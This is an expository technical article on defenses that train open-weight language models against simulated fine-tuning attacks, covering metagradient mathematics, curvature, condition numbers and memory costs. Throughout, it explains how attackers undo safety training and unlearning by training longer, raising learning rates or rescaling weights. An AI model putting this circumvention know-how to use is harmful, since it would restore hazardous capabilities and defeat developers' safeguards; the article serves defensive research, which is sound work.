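# Scaling limits of defenses that differentiate through an attacker's optimization

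## Training a model against a simulated attacker

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before release, its developer may train it to refuse dangerous requests or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, but anyone with the weights can undo that work by training the model further. In one family of defenses, the developer simulates such an attack during training, measures how well it works, and changes the weights so that the same attack would work less well. To find the right change, the developer has to differentiate through the attacker's optimization, which means calculating how a small shift in the starting weights alters the result of a sequence of later training steps. This calculation gets harder and takes more compute as the model grows and the attack gets longer.

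### Why the protection has to be in the weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, close abusive accounts, and patch or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights because, as Hadley explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an open-weight model is a file on other people's machines that the developer can't recall. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially disable external filters, the separate programs that inspect its inputs and outputs. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank one, but Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Destructing Models* that users could remove it by deleting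 a few lines of code. Open-weight models now include very large ones, such as Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4, whose weights were published in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Fine-tuning is the ordinary way to adapt such a model. The user shows it examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model's output is far from the examples), and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure to restore knowledge or behavior that the developer removed or blocked. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress a model's refusals, and other work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards by accident. It also points out that many proposed defenses act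 during a customer's fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Those defenses require a provider who controls the fine-tuning, so for open weights, only defenses that the developer builds in before release can help.

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, distinguish two standards. Under strong resistance, the model stays below a chosen level of harmfulness however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, it eventually crosses that level, but only after more training steps than the attacker can run. Casper and colleagues think only the weaker standard is realistic, since enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and practical methods can at best make that fine-tuning onerous. Some developers of defenses describe their own results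 this way. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) concludes that its method, BECON, "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

Much then depends on the attacker's resources. For Henderson and colleagues, a defense succeeds when an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the released model, given the costs of both gathering data and computing. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights but will not spend a significant fraction of the computation used in the original training. That still allows an enormous range of computing budgets. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard could multiply the attacker's work many times and still leave the attack cheap. They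 say it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data adds a real barrier.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

As a toy example of a simulated attack, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and fully regains a blocked ability at w = 0. If the attacker's loss is ½w² and the learning rate is 0.1, each gradient step multiplies w by 0.9. The developer would like to release the model at w = 1, where it does its ordinary work best, but ten attack steps would then reduce w to about 0.35.

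Those ten steps are the inner loop, a simulated attack that starts from the current weights. In the outer loop, which is the developer's own training, the developer sees that 0.35 is too close to zero, moves the starting weight a little farther from zero, runs the ten steps again, and repeats. A second loss, which grows as w moves away from 1, limits how far the starting weight moves. If the two losses balance at w = 3, ten attack steps end at 1.05, which is farther from the attacker's goal than the original model's starting weight of 1. But an attacker who continues reaches 0.33 at step 21, which is closer to the goal than the 0.35 reached after ten steps on the undefended model.

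Real models have billions of weights, and their loss surfaces are not simple bowls, so the outer loop has better options than retreat. It may find a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one possible mechanism, in which the attack makes little progress at first but continued training carries the model to a steeper region. The paper does not claim that every defense works this way. The weakness in the toy case still applies, though, because the outer loop optimizes only against the attack steps it simulates.

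In symbols, let θ stand for the full list of starting weights. The simulated attack sets θ₀ = θ and then repeats

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇L_h(θₖ)

for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1. Here L_h is the attacker's loss on harmful examples, ∇L_h is its gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest), and α is the learning rate. Attackers often use a more elaborate update rule, but the structure is the same. The end point θ_K is attack(θ), the model that the attacker walks away with. The defender's problem, in essentially the form that Tamirisa and colleagues give it, is to

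minimize over θ:  E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

E is an average over attacks drawn from a collection the defender chooses, which may vary in data, learning rate and other settings. D_TR is a set of examples from the harmful domain, and L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model still performs badly on them. For L_TR, Henderson and colleagues use the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, while Tamirisa and colleagues use a different loss from the attacker's. D_retain is ordinary data, and L_retain rises when the model loses ordinary abilities. λ sets the rate at which the defender trades L_TR against L_retain. Tamirisa and colleagues put a separate weight on each term, but only the ratio affects where the minimum lies, so their weights of 4 and 1 for biosecurity are equivalent to λ = 0.25.

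L_retain is computed on the weights that the developer releases, and L_TR on the weights after the attack. L_retain is needed because, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe, a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, which would make the model useless. The objective doesn't directly reward keeping the released model easy for honest users to fine-tune for harmless tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) require that such fine-tuning remain possible in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, while Rosati and colleagues treat it as desirable but optional.

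Several defenses fit this template. In a survey of fifteen methods, Zloczower and colleagues describe Booster, Antibody and CTRAP as looking ahead by a single harmful step. MLAC (Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring), by Henderson and colleagues, and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues, follow a longer trajectory. Most of these defenses aim to keep the attacked model safe. CTRAP instead trains the model to lose its ordinary abilities once the attack has begun, which would make the resulting harmful model useless to the attacker.

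### MAML in reverse

The two loops come from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) to train models that can learn a new task from a handful of examples. For each practice task i, the algorithm takes one or a few gradient steps from the starting weights θ. With one step, this gives θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). The algorithm then measures the loss Lᵢ at θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task, and updates θ to lower the sum of those losses across tasks. The starting weights are therefore judged only by how well the model performs after a short period of training. Finn, Abbeel and Levine write that the method "trains the model to be easy to fine-tune".

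Tamirisa and colleagues describe MAML as searching for starting weights close to the optimum on many tasks, while their defense searches for starting weights far from the optimum on many attackers' tasks. This is little more than a change of sign in the outer loss, but the circumstances differ much more. A person who fine-tunes a MAML model wants the method to succeed, and Finn and colleagues mention as a convenience that the user can easily continue for additional gradient steps, which are the threat a defender faces.

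### Simulated horizon and attack length

The simulated horizon, K, is the number of attacker steps in each inner loop, while the attack length, T, is the number of training steps that a real attacker, or a tester acting as one, takes. The defender fixes K before releasing the weights, and the attacker, who then has them, chooses T. Zloczower and colleagues therefore argue that a defender cannot rely on out-training the attacker, and that protection has to hold at training budgets larger than those used to build it. They cite an observation from earlier research on inputs designed to fool AI models, that there are few reasonable settings in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

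The horizon ratio is the longest attack length at which protection held, divided by K. In the one-weight example, protection counts as lost once w falls to 0.35, the level the undefended model reached in ten steps. The defended model's protection lasts 20 steps, so with K = 10 its horizon ratio is 2. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 64 steps and by default tested with attacks of 500, so a safeguard that withstood one of these tests would have a ratio of at least 7.8. Henderson and colleagues simulated up to 16 steps and tested with attacks of up to 1,000.

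The ratio is a rough measure. It gives only a lower bound when testers stop before the safeguard fails, and its value depends on what they count as failure. Training steps also vary in size, because a step at a higher learning rate moves the weights farther. The ratio isolates the easiest way for a real attack to differ from the simulated one, which is training for longer, but it doesn't cover other differences. Li, Wang and colleagues also vary the data, the fine-tuning method and the starting point.

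(In the research literature the letter K is a trap. Henderson and colleagues use it for attack steps, as above, but in the MAML paper it counts training examples and in the TAR paper it counts sampled attackers.)

### Two test scores

Researchers often use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to test safeguards meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. It consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote for *The WMDP Benchmark*. They count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues, who used the benchmark for TAR, count 3,668. The questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous material, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable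 to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. To check the proxy, Li, Pan and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. They found that two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after hazardous knowledge was removed.

Random guessing scores 25%, so a successful defense leaves the attacked model near 25%. Without any defense, the Llama-3-8B model in the TAR experiments scored 70.5% on biosecurity and 46.4% on cybersecurity. A score of 35% after an attack would therefore mean that the attacker had recovered about a fifth of the undefended model's accuracy above chance in biosecurity, and nearly half of it in cybersecurity.

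*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests general knowledge in the same way. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing again scores 25%, and experts score an estimated 89.8%. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the subjects closest to the blocked domain and use the rest to measure how much the defense reduces the model's ordinary ability. The score can also show whether an attacked model is still capable enough to be useful to the attacker. Hossain and colleagues, who use the related test MMLU-Pro, report the most harmful result that an attack achieves while lowering the model's score by no more than a tenth.

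### Memory, computation time and horizon

Memory is one of three limits on how far a developer can take this approach. To minimize the objective, the defender needs the metagradient, which is the gradient of L_TR(attack(θ)) with respect to the starting weights θ. An exact calculation must account for every intermediate set of weights in the attack. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a trillion-parameter model occupies 2 terabytes, and a 64-step attack produces 64 successive versions of it.

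Computation time also limits scaling, because the plain form of the method requires a fresh attack at each outer step. Tamirisa and colleagues took 750 outer steps in their knowledge experiments. With a single 64-step attack in each, that would come to 48,000 simulated attacker steps, while a real attacker might take 500.

The remaining limit is the horizon, meaning how far past K the protection lasts. Raising K would make this limit matter less, but a longer simulation takes more computation and, for an exact gradient, more memory or still more recomputation. An attacker who raises T needs only more ordinary fine-tuning.

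## What the gradient through an attacker's training contains

For an attacker who uses plain gradient descent, the metagradient has a short formula. The formula explains why simulating a few dozen steps of an attack can give a useful signal, while simulating thousands can give a misleading signal or none at all.

### One factor for each attack step

Let φₜ be the weights after t attack steps, L the attacker's loss, and α the step size. Each step is φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − α∇L(φₜ), starting from φ₀ = θ. Suppose the defender shifts θ by a tiny amount δ. The attacker then computes its first gradient at θ + δ, which changes that gradient by H₀δ, where H₀ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of L at θ. After one step, the weights have therefore shifted by δ − αH₀δ, or (I − αH₀)δ, where I is the identity matrix.

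Every later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this kind. After K steps, the metagradient is

(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) ⋯ (I − αH_{K−1}) ∇L_TR(φ_K)

where Hₜ is the Hessian at φₜ and the last term is the ordinary gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the end of the attack. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive the same product for MAML by applying the chain rule one step at a time. A computer evaluates it from right to left, starting with the final gradient and working back through the attack to its first step. MLAC uses the Hessian factors, while TAR drops them to save memory and computation.

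For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. But the calculation needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute efficiently without building the full matrix, as Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. They also cover optimizers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients. The formula must then track both the weights and the running averages. The Hessian still appears at every step, multiplied by a matrix that describes how strongly the optimizer's update responds to the gradient.

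Nichol and colleagues expand the product for small learning rates and average it over random batches of training examples. Two terms dominate. One is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the starting weights, and the other is the gradient of the inner product between the gradients on two different batches. MAML lowers the loss and raises this inner product, which is large when a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other.

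A defender who reverses the sign, as Henderson and colleagues do, raises the harmful loss at release and makes the gradients on different harmful batches agree less, so what the attacker learns from one batch helps less with the next. Raising the loss requires no simulated attack, but the inner-product term comes from simulating one, and its relative weight grows in proportion to α and to the number of steps. The approximation holds only while α times the number of steps is small, so it describes attacks with few, small steps.

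### A loss with one weight

Longer attacks are easiest to follow with a single weight and the loss L = ½λφ², which has its minimum, the attacker's goal, at φ = 0. The Hessian is then just the number λ, which measures how sharply the loss curves. (From here on λ stands for curvature, not for the defender's trade-off between two losses.) Each step multiplies φ by 1 − αλ, and the loss depends on φ², so the share of the harmful loss left after T steps is

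(1 − αλ)^(2T)

With αλ = 0.001, about 88% of the loss remains after 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attack, and 37% remains after 500 steps, the length of TAR's default test attack. The remaining share falls to 13.5% after 1,000 steps and to 2 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000. With αλ = 0.1, as in the earlier one-weight example, the remaining share is about 10⁻⁶ after 64 steps.

If the defender's loss is the attacker's with the sign reversed, the metagradient is, apart from its sign, the starting slope λθ multiplied by the same share, (1 − αλ)^(2T). Half of those factors come from the Hessian product and half from the shrinking of the final gradient. The defender's training signal therefore fades as fast as the protection does. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty for MAML, where the dependence of the final weights on the starting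 weights vanishes as the number of inner steps grows. Its remedy is to add a penalty to the inner loop for moving away from θ, which keeps the final weights dependent on θ. The penalty suits an honest user who wants to adapt a model without moving far from it, but an attacker has no reason to accept it, so a defender who simulated it would be training against a weaker attacker than the real one.

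The loss surface of a model with many weights curves by different amounts in different directions. Near a minimum, each direction behaves like a separate one-weight problem with its own λ. If all directions start equally far from the minimum, the metagradient after T simulated steps is largest in the direction where αλ = 1/(2T + 1), or about 0.008 for 64 steps. In that direction, 37% of the harmful loss is left at step 64, but only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of it is left at step 1,000. A slower direction with αλ = 0.001 would still have 13.5% left at step 1,000, but it contributes less than a third as much to the metagradient. In this simple model, the outer loop most strongly adjusts the directions in which harmful loss persists for about as long as the simulation lasts.

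### Where lasting protection could come from

If every start leads to the same minimum, as in the quadratic case, no choice of θ protects permanently. Starting farther away delays the attacker, but the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting loss. In the earlier example, tripling the starting weight multiplied the harmful loss by nine and added about ten steps. Multiplying the loss by 100 adds 22 steps along a direction with αλ = 0.1 and about 2,300 along a slower one with αλ = 0.001.

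*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related argument about unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The paper looks for properties of the weights that predict, without running an attack, how well the removal will survive further training. It argues that the total distance the weights have moved is too crude a measure, and that a robust model should have changed mainly in the weights that matter for the removed knowledge and little in those that matter for everything else.

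Instead of relying on distance, a defender could try to place θ in a different basin, so that the attack settles into a minimum at which the model is still harmless. A basin is a region from which gradient descent reaches the same minimum. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt this would work. They argue that high-loss minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. They are equally doubtful about distance, because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks.

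What remains is weak resistance, from directions slow enough to outlast the attacker's budget.

### Curvature and the attacker's learning rate

An attacker who meets a slow direction will want to raise the learning rate, but the steepest direction limits how high it can go. If αλ exceeds 2 in any direction, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous one and the training diverges. The learning rate therefore has to stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature, and a standard safe choice is 1/λ_max. At that rate, αλ in the flattest direction is λ_min/λ_max, and the number of steps needed there grows in proportion to the inverse, λ_max/λ_min, which is called the condition number. A condition number of 1,000 gives the slow case above, with 13.5% of the loss left at step 1,000. With a condition number of 100,000, about 82% of the loss in the flattest direction would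 remain after 10,000 steps.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines immunization against an attacker who keeps a model's internal features fixed and trains a linear classifier on them. The model is immunized if the harmful task's condition number is much higher with those features than with the raw data, the ordinary task's condition number is no higher, and the model still performs well on the ordinary task.

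For linear models, Zheng and colleagues also identify when no choice of features can raise one condition number and lower the other. This happens when the harmful and ordinary data vary in the same directions, with the same order of importance, because the Hessian depends on both the features and the directions in which the data vary. Closely related subjects, such as hazardous and ordinary biology, seem most likely to have this problem. Zheng and colleagues found that their method still worked on two kinds of deep image-recognition network, although the theory doesn't cover them.

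A cruder way to raise a condition number is to undo some of the training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) observes that a network's weights typically have a higher condition number before training than after it, so it repeatedly blends the trained weights with random ones.

However, a high condition number does not guarantee a slow attack. The classical result behind the argument is an upper bound on the distance that remains after t steps, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that the actual distance can shrink faster than this bound. If most of the harmful loss lies along steep directions, the attacker removes it quickly, no matter how flat the flattest direction is. The paper derives new bounds that also depend on the size of the harmful gradients, and its method, BECON, is therefore designed to place the model on a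 plateau where those gradients are small.

In its experiments, the plateau term reduced harmful answers more than the condition-number term did. The test customized Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, and measured the share of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged. That share was 23.9% without the defense, 20.1% with the condition-number term alone, 10.4% with the plateau term alone, and 3.7% with both.

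A plateau alone is not enough either. In the quadratic case, only the product αλ of learning rate and curvature matters, so an attacker can cancel a 100-fold reduction in every curvature by multiplying the learning rate by 100. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues raise this objection to simple flattening, which allows larger stable learning rates. The defender needs to keep some direction steep to limit the learning rate, so that progress in the other directions stays slow.

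By the same reasoning, while αλ is small, multiplying the learning rate by some factor has about the same effect as multiplying the number of training steps by that factor. BECON's results against attackers who train only on harmful data roughly fit this. After a baseline attack of five epochs, or passes through the data, the moderation model flagged 1.0% of answers. Four times as many epochs raised this to 27.5%, and a learning rate five times higher raised it to 34.3%. Ten times as many epochs raised it to 50.2%, and a learning rate ten times higher raised it to 47.9%. RepNoise, another defense in the same comparison, fits less well, at 43.4% for ten times the epochs and 54.5% for ten times the learning rate. Even so, a horizon ratio measured at one learning rate is a weak guide to the ratio at another.

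SpecDef, a method by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, takes the curvature argument to its extreme. It multiplies the strongest responses of a few layers by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss surface becomes extremely steep in some directions. Any learning rate low enough to be stable is then too low for the model to learn anything. With a factor of 10,000, attempts to restore unlearned knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B diverged at all five learning rates tested.

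But they also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast convergence against their method and a broad class of others by enlarging the model. The overhead grows only linearly with the model's size. They still consider such methods useful against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around them.

### Exploding and erratic metagradients

The Hessian product can also grow without limit. Where the loss surface curves downward, as it does on the ridge between two basins, λ is negative and 1 − αλ is greater than 1. If αλ stayed at −0.1, each step would multiply the effect of a small shift by 1.1, making it about 450 times as large after 64 steps and more than 10⁴¹ times as large after 1,000. The latter exceeds the range of the 32-bit numbers commonly used in training, so the computer would record infinity. A direction with αλ above 2 also causes growth, with the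 sign flipping at each step.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, show that this happens in many systems that repeat a step, from physics simulations to neural network training. In one experiment, they trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using a neural network as the optimizer, and differentiated through the training with respect to the optimizer's weights. They fixed the data, so nothing in the process was random. Over a few steps, the result varied smoothly as they shifted the optimizer's weights. Over more steps, the curve had both smooth and jagged stretches. In the jagged stretches, the variance of the metagradient under small random shifts in those weights grew exponentially with the number of steps. But many randomly chosen directions gave flat curves, and for the illustration they picked the starting point and direction that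 showed the instability best out of ten.

For a defender who hopes to steer the attack into another basin, the problem is that the metagradient doesn't indicate how far away a safer basin lies. Deep inside a basin, the end point hardly depends on θ, so the metagradient vanishes. On the ridge, a tiny shift sends the attack to a different minimum, and the metagradient explodes. Metz and colleagues describe the same two regimes in a simulation that packs disks into a box, where they tried to tune the disks' size by differentiating through the packing procedure. If the disks started close to a stable packing, small changes led to the same final arrangement and the gradient was useful. If they started at random, small changes led to different arrangements and spoiled the gradient.

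Averaging over many slightly different runs makes the surface smoother, but if the gradients grow exponentially, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. A black-box estimate avoids the product by shifting the weights at random, running the training, and comparing the results. Its variance stays manageable, but Metz and colleagues note that it performs poorly as the number of dimensions increases, and a language model has billions of parameters.

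Another remedy is to take smaller steps. *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) proves that MAML with N inner steps converges if the inner learning rate is of order 1/N, and that the computation then grows only linearly with N. The quadratic case shows why this helps, since (1 + 1/N)^N stays below 2.72 for every N. But taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, moves the simulated attack only about as far as before, which is much less far than a real attacker gets by training ten times longer at the original learning rate.

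Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem at a larger scale in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They computed metagradients through thousands of training steps and found that, for standard training routines, these were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. Approximation error did not cause this, because their REPLAY algorithm computes metagradients exactly.

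They responded by measuring how smoothly the outcome of training depends on its set-up. Let f(z) be the result of training with set-up z, v a direction in which to change the set-up, and h a small distance. The metasmoothness of f at z in the direction v is

| [f(z + 2hv) − f(z + hv)]/h − [f(z + hv) − f(z)]/h | / h

This measure compares the slope over one short interval with the slope over the next, so a small value means a smooth dependence. Computing it takes three training runs and no metagradient. Because the raw number is hard to interpret, Engstrom and colleagues also use a score between −1 and 1, where a high score means smooth. They check whether each of the trained model's weights moves in the same direction over both intervals, and give more influence to the weights that move most.

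Their case study trained ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, while they varied the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard training routines scored badly. Batch size and network width affected the score, but the crucial changes were scaling the final layer's output and placing batch normalization (which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range) before each nonlinear operation instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. The score also strongly predicted whether following the metagradient would produce the intended change in the trained model.

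These results are encouraging for people who control the training they differentiate through, but a defender controls only part of it. Width, normalization and output scaling are part of the released model, so a developer would have to set them before the original training, which might reduce performance. The attacker chooses the batch size and learning rate. A defender who simulates only smooth attacks will get useful metagradients for those attacks, but a real attacker need not train that way. The case study also varied training images rather than starting weights, and a small vision network may be a poor guide to a large language model.

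### What a guarantee would have to constrain

A defender might try to remove the harmful information itself, so that nothing is left to recover, instead of just slowing an attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this does not guarantee a slow attack, even when the mutual information between a model's outputs and the right answers is zero. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so when it is zero, nobody can do better than chance from those outputs, however they decode them.

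Their counterexample has one weight. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer, but the attacker can still use the input feature that the task depends on. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², and a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes a from 0 to 1, where the model is always right. In the terms used above, αλ = 1, so the factor 1 − αλ is zero. The step ends at a = 1 from any starting value, so the metagradient is exactly zero.

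A second example shows that models with identical outputs can respond differently to training. Suppose the model outputs abX, where a and b are its weights. Both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) give an output of zero, which carries no information. From (0, 1), one gradient step again solves the task. At (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights. This protection is fragile because the point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so a small random nudge is enough to start the attack.

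Recovery can also slow down without any loss of information. In another one-weight model, training includes one harmful example followed by many safe ones. Each safe step shrinks what the model learned from the harmful example by a constant factor, so the attacker starts from a higher loss, but the sign of the weight still gives the harmful answer exactly.

To see whether this matters in larger models, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues compared two 6.9-billion-parameter language models from the earlier Deep Ignorance project, one trained on data filtered to exclude hazardous material and the other on unfiltered data. After 293 steps of an attack on biosecurity questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training questions, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. They also rescaled some of the weights, which changes the effect of a gradient step but leaves every output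 the same. The rescaled filtered model reached 69.3% after the same number of steps. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model, raising its median time to reach 60% from 125 steps to 225, compared with 150 for the filtered model in its original form. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used only three runs per setting and one type of attack, but rescaling removed or reversed the apparent advantage of filtering without changing what either model could do at release.

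The condition-number argument has the same weakness, because curvature depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself. Training that is slow along some direction in the released model may be fast after a rescaling that takes little compute. A defender who simulates an attack from the released weights won't detect this without also simulating the rescaling.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that a guarantee has to constrain the dynamics of the attack. It would have to limit an attacker's progress along every permitted path, including paths that begin with a rescaling, and hold for the fastest-training version of the model that the attacker can reach. That requires limiting step size and controlling how the model's responsiveness to training changes during the attack, which no measurement at release can do on its own. Their convergence analysis gives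 an upper bound on the number of steps an attacker needs, but a guarantee of resistance requires a lower bound that holds for every permitted attack.

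## Memory and computation for exact gradients

To compute the exact metagradient, a defender multiplies a vector by the factor (I − αHₜ) for each step of the simulated attack. Each multiplication takes only a few times as much compute as an ordinary training step. Memory is the harder problem because the multiplications go through the attack's steps in reverse order.

### Why backpropagation revisits every attack step

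The attack produces weights φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_K, and backpropagation goes through them in reverse. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes this backward pass as a loop. The state at step t is everything the optimizer carries from one step to the next, which for Adam means the weights and two running averages for each weight. Δₜ is the gradient of the final loss with respect to that state. The loop starts with Δ_K, the ordinary gradient at the end of the attack. Then, for each t from K − 1 down to 0, it loads the state and the batch of examples from step t and computes Δₜ from Δₜ₊₁ by differentiating through that single step. *MAGIC* also adds up a contribution from the examples at every step, to measure how training examples affect a model. A defender needs only the metagradient, which is the part of Δ₀ for the weights.

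An exact gradient calculation needs the attacker's weights from each step because the Hessian of a neural network's loss changes as the weights change. If the loss were quadratic, the Hessian would be constant and the calculation would not need the earlier weights.

One alternative to storing old states is to run the attack backwards, recovering φₜ from φₜ₊₁ by undoing the update, but this doesn't suit the problem well. Engstrom and colleagues decided against it because even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible, and reversible methods suffer from rounding errors. Kemaev and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend it for optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, but they leave the implementation to others.

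The other alternative is forward-mode differentiation, which computes derivatives as the attack runs. Each pass gives the derivative for one direction of change in the starting weights, so the full gradient for a model with 8 billion weights would take 8 billion passes. Reverse mode, or ordinary backpropagation, computes the whole gradient of a single number in one pass, but it needs the attack's intermediate results.

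### Activations and stored states

Most of those intermediate results are activations, the values that each layer produces on the way to the model's output. Let |A| be the memory that one step's activations take up, |θ| the memory for the weights, and |v| the memory for the optimizer's other variables. If a program treats the whole attack as one long computation and keeps everything, its peak memory is proportional to

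K(|A| + |θ| + |v|)

Kemaev and colleagues give this formula, in which T is the number of simulated steps. Naive differentiation is impractical even for very small models. According to Engstrom and colleagues, differentiating this way through the training of a handwritten-digit classifier would require terabytes of memory.

The standard remedy is gradient checkpointing. The program saves only the state at the start of each step and throws the activations away. When the backward pass reaches a step, the program reruns it from the saved state, regenerates the activations, differentiates, and discards them again. Peak memory falls to the order of

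|A| + K(|θ| + |v|)

at the price of roughly one extra run of the attack. The saving is large because activations usually take much more memory than weights and optimizer variables together. Kemaev and colleagues note that a single inner step typically fills the accelerator's memory already.

The first term is called dynamic memory because the program reuses the same space at every step, and the second is called static memory because the saved states occupy their space throughout. For a defender, the static term matters more as the simulation gets longer, because only that term grows with K.

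### Forward-over-reverse differentiation

MixFlow-MG, the method that Kemaev and colleagues propose, reduces the dynamic term. It changes how the program multiplies the Hessian by a vector.

Standard software does this by reverse-over-reverse differentiation. It computes the attacker's gradient by backpropagation, then backpropagates through that whole calculation, which means storing the intermediate results of the first backward pass as well as the activations. But the product of a Hessian H with a vector u is also the rate at which the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction u:

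Hu = d/dε ∇L(φ + εu), at ε = 0

Forward-over-reverse differentiation computes how fast a gradient changes as the parameters move in a given direction. The program computes the gradient once and tracks each intermediate number's rate of change as it goes. It doesn't need to store the intermediate results of the inner backward pass.

The backward loop requires the product with the vector on the left of the Hessian, while forward mode computes the product with the vector on the right. The two are equal if the loss has continuous second derivatives, because the Hessian is then symmetric. Automatic differentiation software never builds the matrix and so cannot detect the symmetry, which means the programmer has to specify the faster forward-mode product. Every open-source library for this kind of meta-learning that Kemaev and colleagues checked used the slower default.

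Block rematerialization, which applies checkpointing to each layer of the network, increases the saving further. The default method still has to store data for every layer, but forward-over-reverse differentiation can use one buffer for all of them, so its advantage grows with the depth of the model. Storing the attacker's gradient at each step also increases the saving, because the program does not have to compute it again during the backward pass.

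For a language model with 489 million weights, the default method required 371 GB of GPU memory. The weights and Adam averages take up only about 6 GB at 12 bytes per weight, so nearly all of this memory held intermediate results. Block rematerialization alone reduced the total to 180 GB. Adding forward-over-reverse differentiation reduced it only slightly further, to 175 GB, but also saving the gradients reduced it to 55 GB.

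The main experiment covered three tasks, of which MAML was the closest to a tamper-resistance defense. The models had 57 to 306 million weights, and the runs used 2, 4 or 8 inner steps. Dynamic memory fell by about 75% in four-fifths of the configurations. Each outer step also took up to 25% less time on GPUs and up to 20% less on TPUs (Google's AI chips), with a median reduction of 12% on both.

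These time savings are relative to a default that already uses block rematerialization, which itself adds time. A model with 44 million weights was small enough to run on a TPU without any of the changes, and each outer step took 0.75 seconds. A step took 1.05 seconds with block rematerialization alone and 0.94 seconds with the full method. MixFlow-MG therefore makes memory-saving differentiation faster, but a defender with enough memory might get faster steps without it.

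In a second experiment, Kemaev and colleagues varied model size from 44 million to 16 billion weights, always with two inner steps. The saving in dynamic memory grew with model size and leveled off at a factor of about 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on TPUs. The experiment compared memory requirements, and many of the programs could not have run unmodified. From about a billion weights upward, the default version would have needed more than ten times the memory of any available device.

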